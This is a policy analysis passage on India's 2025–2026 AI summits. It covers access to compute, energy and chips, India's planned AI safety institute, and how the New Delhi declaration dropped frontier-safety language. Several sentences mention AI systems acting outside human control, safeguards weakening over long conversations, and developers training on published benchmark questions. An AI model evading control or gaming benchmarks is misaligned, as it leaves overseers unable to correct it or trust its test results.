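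A company could usefully promise a hospital two years' notice before withdrawing a model, but it could not promise to defy its own government's order to withdraw it sooner. A real guarantee would need a commitment from Washington, which might not last long, judging by the history of the AI Diffusion Rules.

Participants therefore also suggested keeping model weights inside the country and running more AI on local devices. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that a ministry has already downloaded, but the ministry has to maintain it and will not automatically get improvements. Roundtable participants also worried that proprietary models were pulling ahead of open ones, which would leave poorer countries building on weaker technology.

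That gap still existed a year later. The best open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese and some months behind the strongest proprietary ones. The lag matters little for sorting text messages about pregnancy, but much more for cyber defence or scientific research. Participants in April had hoped that India would adopt American open models, and the Chinese lead undercuts that plan. A government that distrusts both Chinese developers and American export policy has to accept either lower quality or some risk.

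### What governments put in the Charter

The February summit's main proposal for widening access was the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. In the declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, the signatories describe the charter as a "voluntary and non-binding framework". Its stated aims are to widen access to the basic resources for AI, help countries innovate for local needs and make their AI sectors more resilient, within the limits of national law. According to the official summary reported by ThePrint, access should also be affordable.

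These aims match what speakers asked for at the GTS. They are broad enough to cover both sides of the argument about ownership, since a national GPU cluster and a shared regional one would each count as access. The Charter does not require any government to supply chips, money or computing time, and it cannot give the Menlo Park participants the guarantee they wanted.

The declaration first had 86 signatories, including the United States and China, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, which also reported criticism that the text was too generic to protect the public. Asianet Newsable's *New Delhi AI Declaration grows to 91 signatories with 3 new nations* reported the later increase to 91. Signing the declaration did not mean adopting the Charter, because the signatories only "take note of" it, a phrase diplomats use to acknowledge a document without approving or rejecting it.

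The weak wording probably helped get the United States and China onto the same list, and a Charter with quotas for shared compute would have had far fewer supporters. EnterpriseAM, a business news service, was more positive and saw the summit's focus on compute as a roadmap for countries that want to build their own AI systems. It also reported $250 billion in pledges for AI infrastructure, all of it in India. Egypt and Kenya, which co-chaired the working group on AI resources, secured no comparable pledges that week.

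### Electricity, water and chips

More compute also requires more electricity. A high-end GPU uses roughly 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so Vaishnaw's 200,000 GPUs would draw about 300 megawatts. India's cloud data centres have a capacity of about 1,280 megawatts, which the government expects to grow four- or fivefold by 2030.

Participants in the April dialogue on AI infrastructure called reliable power critical, and those in a separate session looked to nuclear energy, including small reactors. They wanted India to amend its nuclear liability law, which had discouraged suppliers, and S. Jaishankar, the external affairs minister, publicly agreed that it needed changing. Parliament passed a new nuclear law in December 2025. The government had announced plans to amend the old laws in its February 2025 budget, before the Global Technology Summit, so the conference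 supported a reform already under way. New reactors take years to build, so most of the electricity for GPUs ordered in 2026 will come from the existing grid, where coal still generates the largest share.

Water is a more local problem. Many data centres cool their equipment by evaporating water, and an often-quoted industry average is 1.8 litres for each kilowatt-hour the computers use. At that rate, one megawatt of computing evaporates about 16 million litres a year. Bengaluru and Chennai, which together have about a third of India's data-centre capacity, have suffered severe water shortages. Operators can use closed or air-based cooling instead, but this often uses more electricity.

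The April panel on energy was optimistic, pointing to solar-powered micro data centres that need no water and to efficient models that also save their owners money. In the February declaration, governments stressed the importance of energy-efficient AI, according to EnterpriseAM. This emphasis on efficiency again favours small models over national clusters, since a government that matches the model to the task needs fewer resources.

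Chips are the hardest part of computing infrastructure to make domestically. The Menlo Park participants advised India to prioritise data centres over semiconductor manufacturing in the near term. The government is pursuing both, and has set aside 760 billion rupees for its semiconductor programme, about seven times the IndiaAI Mission's budget. Private investors are paying for much of the data-centre expansion, including a $15 billion Google project in Visakhapatnam, so the gap in overall effort between chips and data centres is smaller than the gap in public funding.

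Krishnan said in November 2026 that India hoped to have its own GPU within two years, according to IANS's *India targets indigenous GPU development in 2 years to boost semiconductor ambitions* (2026). Even if designers meet that date, they will probably need a foreign factory to make an advanced chip, and developers will need a reason to move their software from Nvidia's chips. Konark Bhandari of Carnegie India has argued against a "sovereignty moonshot". His warning deserves to be taken seriously because demand for the existing GPUs is weak, and a domestic chip would add to the supply without giving any ministry a budget to use it.

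### The tenth summit

Control of supply was again a central subject when the GTS returned to New Delhi on 2–4 December 2026. The theme was *Pravaah*, Hindi for "flow", and Free Press Journal's *India To Host 10th Global Technology Summit In New Delhi* (2026) listed AI, technology partnerships, security and digital governance among the topics. Carnegie India's *2026 Global Technology Summit* (2026) describes the focus as consolidating partnerships while countries rearrange their supply chains to reduce risk.

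Jaishankar spoke on 3 December and called the state of the world an "unstable equilibrium". He argued that governments and a few institutions once kept nuclear and space technology to themselves, but that commercial products and open-source software now spread too fast for any country to control. According to Open Magazine's *AI, innovation and geopolitics* (2026), he wanted India to respond with stronger national capabilities, reliable supply chains and trusted international partners.

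His account of diffusion fits models and applications better than chips. Anyone can copy an open-weight model, but only a few companies can make the hardware to train new ones. He therefore needs partners as well as capability. Indian companies run the machines in the national GPU pool, and American companies design the chips.

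## What place did AI safety have in the meetings and at the summit?

When governments met at Bletchley Park in 2023, they used "safety" mainly to mean preventing severe harm from frontier AI. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they warned that people might deliberately misuse the most capable models or fail to control them. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and wrote of "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

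When speakers at Carnegie India's meetings talked about AI safety, they more often meant that systems already in use should be reliable, fair and accountable. For example, a crop-advice service should not ruin a farmer with bad advice, and a court's transcription software should not change what a witness said. This differs only in emphasis from the position of the Bletchley governments, which also mentioned fairness, bias and accountability.

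The two kinds of safety require different work. Checking whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon requires specialists, secure facilities and preferably access to the model before its release. Testers need nurses who speak Marathi to check whether a health chatbot gives dangerous advice in that language.

### What speakers proposed in April

Carnegie India's account of the April 2025 GTS includes three proposals on safety. India should set up an AI Safety Institute "rooted in democratic values", build on the voluntary commitments companies made at earlier summits, and make safety tools more widely available. The proposal about tools came from the panel on the promise of AI, whose speakers saw such tools largely as a way to remove bias. The account does not explain how democratic values would shape the institute's work or which models it would test.

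A panel on AI and cybersecurity did discuss severe harm. Speakers warned of autonomous malware and said that AI was making cyberterrorism possible for people with less technical skill. They wanted principles that apply to any technology instead of special rules for AI, and advised countries to plan for rapid recovery as well as prevention. Planning for rapid recovery makes sense for an attack on a power grid, but it would be of little use against an engineered pandemic.

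Safety was less prominent in the public part of the December meeting, where none of the four sessions was mainly about it. Republic World (2025), which also announced the Innovation Dialogue, described trust, security and the right regulatory balance as shared concerns. The main official event on safety, IIT Madras' *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025), was in Chennai on the same day, so nobody could attend both in person.

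Other organisations linked safety to the spread of AI. ORF Middle East (2026) lists a "Workshop on Safe AI Adoption at Scale" that ORF held with the EkStep Foundation in Cape Town in November 2025.

### Why testing single answers is not enough

The Atlantic Council has published a hypothetical example of a farm-advice system trained to be accurate on average. Such a system may fail in extreme weather, when a smallholder most needs it. Because farmers act on confident forecasts, a wrong one can do more harm than a tentative forecast that turns out to be right.

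Mistakes can also build up during a conversation. Suppose a farmer asks a chatbot why the leaves on her cotton are turning yellow. The chatbot wrongly assumes that she irrigates the field and blames a lack of nitrogen. She later asks how much fertiliser to buy, and then how large a loan she needs. Each answer follows from the one before, so a tester who saw only the last one might approve it, even though the farmer ends up in debt for fertiliser that her dry field cannot use.

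If each reply has a 1 percent chance of introducing a mistake like this, independently of the others, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 replies is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. On a test of single replies, the same chatbot would score 99 percent. Real mistakes are not independent, and a good chatbot may correct itself, but long conversations are a known weakness. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones.

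The model is also only one part of the service. If speech recognition, the weather data and the model each work 95 percent of the time, again independently, all three work at once only about 86 percent of the time. So testers need to try whole conversations, by voice and in the farmer's language, and check whether a human adviser takes over when something goes wrong. This is slow and expensive for a start-up, which is a good reason for a public institute or shared testing tools.

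### India's safety institute

Before the April proposal for an institute, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the electronics minister, had already announced an IndiaAI Safety Institute. He did so on 30 January 2025, ten weeks before the GTS, and planned it as a network of universities and other partners. Carnegie India's researchers had been discussing such institutes since 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment, some experts at the time expected the international network of institutes to set global standards, while others thought it would produce norms at best.

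In 2025, the British and American governments dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February, and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June.

India's plans developed slowly. The government's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 give the institute an advisory role. Vikaspedia's *India AI Governance Guidelines* summarises this role as providing technical expertise on trust and safety, while sector regulators keep their enforcement powers. The short-term goals include voluntary commitments and better access to safety tools, both of which speakers had also wanted in April. PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a government explainer published the day before the summit opened, still listed the institute among the bodies the guidelines recommended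 establishing.

By October 2026, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), was warning that if India waited, others would decide what AI safety means for developing countries. So twenty months after the minister's announcement, it was still not settled whether India had its own institute.

The same month, Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, called for wider international consultation on safety rules, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, pointed out that India lacked benchmarks of its own. An institute that has only foreign tests will mostly find the failures that foreign researchers thought to look for.

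A day later, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, covering AI safety, deepfakes and harm to users, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). The paper is late. The ministry blames developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). The article also mentions global concern about AI and encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI had announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The ministry is thus citing frontier risks as a reason to delay India's policy on everyday harms too.

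### What governments endorsed in February

The AI Impact Summit's declaration has a section for each of the seven working groups. The table is based on the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs.

| Section | What governments supported | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI Resources | Affordable access to the resources needed to develop and use AI | "Take note of" the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
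| Economic Growth and Social Good | Open-source applications and the spread of use cases | "Take note of" the Global AI Impact Commons |
| Secure and Trusted AI | Security, voluntary measures led by industry, technical solutions and policies that enable innovation | "Recognize" the development of the Trusted AI Commons and its guidance note |
| Science | Better access to AI research infrastructure | "Take note of" a network of AI for science institutions |
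| Access for Social Empowerment | Cooperation to help more people use AI | "Take note of" the development of a platform for sharing knowledge |
| Human Capital | Training, AI literacy and reskilling | "Take note of" guiding principles and a workforce playbook |
| Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | Energy-efficient and affordable AI | "Recognize" guiding principles and "take note of" an infrastructure playbook |

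The declaration is a political statement that imposes no legal duties, deadlines or reporting requirements. "Recognize" is slightly more favourable than "take note of", but neither commits a government to do anything. Only 25 countries and international organisations endorsed the Charter itself, according to Singh and colleagues.

The official list of the declaration's endorsers has 92 entries: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Earlier totals were lower because governments kept joining. The final list includes all the G7 countries, China, Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine. Nigeria and South Africa are not on it, although Nigeria co-chaired the working group on inclusion.

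Leaders negotiated little of the declaration's wording in New Delhi. The final text is almost identical to a draft that EU officials circulated on 10 February, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), with only small corrections. The Council marked the draft for limited distribution, but it is on the Council's public server. The draft already had the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", although the working group was called Safe and Trusted AI.

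### Counting the word "safety"

Tejas Bharadwaj of Carnegie India compared the four summit declarations in the collection by Singh and colleagues. He counted 15 references to AI safety at Bletchley, 14 at Seoul, 6 at Paris and none at New Delhi. The last figure is correct, since the New Delhi text contains neither "safe" nor "safety".

The counts for the first two summits depend on a broad definition. The Bletchley text reaches 15 only if one counts every use of "safe" as well as "safety". *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) reaches 14 only if one includes the title and the word "safeguards". The exact phrase "AI safety" appears seven times in the Seoul text, more than in the Bletchley text, so by this stricter measure the references increased before they disappeared.

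Bharadwaj's numbers of endorsers also need correcting:

- **Bletchley:** His figure of 28 countries and the EU is right for the summit itself, and New Zealand joined in October 2024.
- **Seoul:** Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, not nine and the EU. His own table names all ten.
- **Paris:** He gives 57 states in the essay and 58 countries, plus the EU and the African Union Commission, in the table.
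- **New Delhi:** He gives 92 countries plus the EU and IFAD, which counts the last two twice.

He lists India as a notable omission at the Seoul summit. India did not sign the leaders' declaration, but it was one of 27 countries that joined a ministerial statement the next day, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers called for "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" ("The World and Japan" Database, 2024).

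Britain dropped "safety" from its AI institute's name, but the institute still tests models for biological and cyber risks, which were central at Bletchley. The change in what governments agreed is therefore better evidence of a retreat than how often the word appears. At Bletchley, they named misuse and loss of control, called for safety testing and described a better understanding of the risks as "especially urgent". In New Delhi, they agreed that a better understanding "remains important", and the declaration does not say what its "potential security aspects" are.

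### The Trusted AI Commons

Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, who chaired the Safe and Trusted AI working group, told the December conclave that the group wanted "equitable access to AI safety resources", according to IIT Madras. The group proposed what Bharadwaj calls an AI Safety Commons, a shared repository for testing, evaluating and deploying AI systems in the Global South. In the declaration, this became the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary platform for technical resources, tools, benchmarks and best practices that anyone can adapt.

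This is close to what speakers had wanted in April, and it could save a Kenyan hospital from designing its own tests. It would do less about frontier risks, because companies would not have to hand over unreleased models for a public benchmark. Developers may also train on published questions, deliberately or not, which makes the scores unreliable, so local testers would need to write new questions and keep some private.

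In February, governments recognised only "the development of" the platform, so it was apparently unfinished. It is unclear how much of it is now in use.

### Did the summit neglect frontier risks?

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic and a former AI safety researcher, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" in February 2025. He wanted the next summit to prioritize the security risks of advanced AI, including misuse and systems that act outside human control. The declaration from that summit, held in New Delhi, mentioned neither of these risks.

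The declaration also omitted the International AI Safety Report, the scientific assessment that governments had commissioned after Bletchley. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, chairs the report, and its second edition came out two weeks before the summit. The charge of neglect is fair, at least for the declaration. The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments did not make up for this, because they dealt with usage data and languages.

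Bharadwaj defends the change of emphasis, arguing that India balanced competing approaches by linking public trust to innovation and widening safety to include security. The United States and the United Kingdom signed the declaration, after refusing to sign the one in Paris, and so did China and Russia. A declaration about frontier safety would have achieved little without the countries that build most frontier models.

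The argument works best for the United States. Its vice-president, JD Vance, had complained in Paris about excessive regulation, and the New Delhi declaration contains none. Britain, by contrast, had wanted more clarity on global governance and more attention to national security. The declaration uses the word "security" but contains almost nothing about governance, so Britain may have signed partly because it required so little. China had already signed at both Bletchley and Paris, so India did not need new language to win it over.

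The signatories' commitments on safety are too vague for later summits to build on, which limits the value of their broad support. Still, bringing the United States and China into the same process may make a later agreement easier.

### American opposition and the Geneva summit

According to Bharadwaj, the US delegation in New Delhi strongly opposed any mechanism for the global governance of AI and preferred regulatory and voluntary frameworks under national policy. He concludes that leading AI countries have little interest in a watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The US signed the declaration, which is consistent with its position because the declaration creates no such body.

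Bharadwaj proposes that Switzerland use the 2027 Geneva summit to try to turn "security" and "trustworthiness" into norms that countries can comply with. He also wants it to start discussions about having AI models audited by an independent institution modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

The audit proposal is the more promising of the two. CERN's member states share the cost of equipment that few could afford alone, and evaluating AI models is also expensive. A similar institution for AI audits could address safety in both senses, with one team testing for dangerous capabilities and another checking medical advice in Amharic or Hindi. It could publish results without regulating anyone, which the US government might find easier to tolerate. But it could test closed models properly only if companies gave it access, and nothing governments signed in New Delhi requires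 them to.
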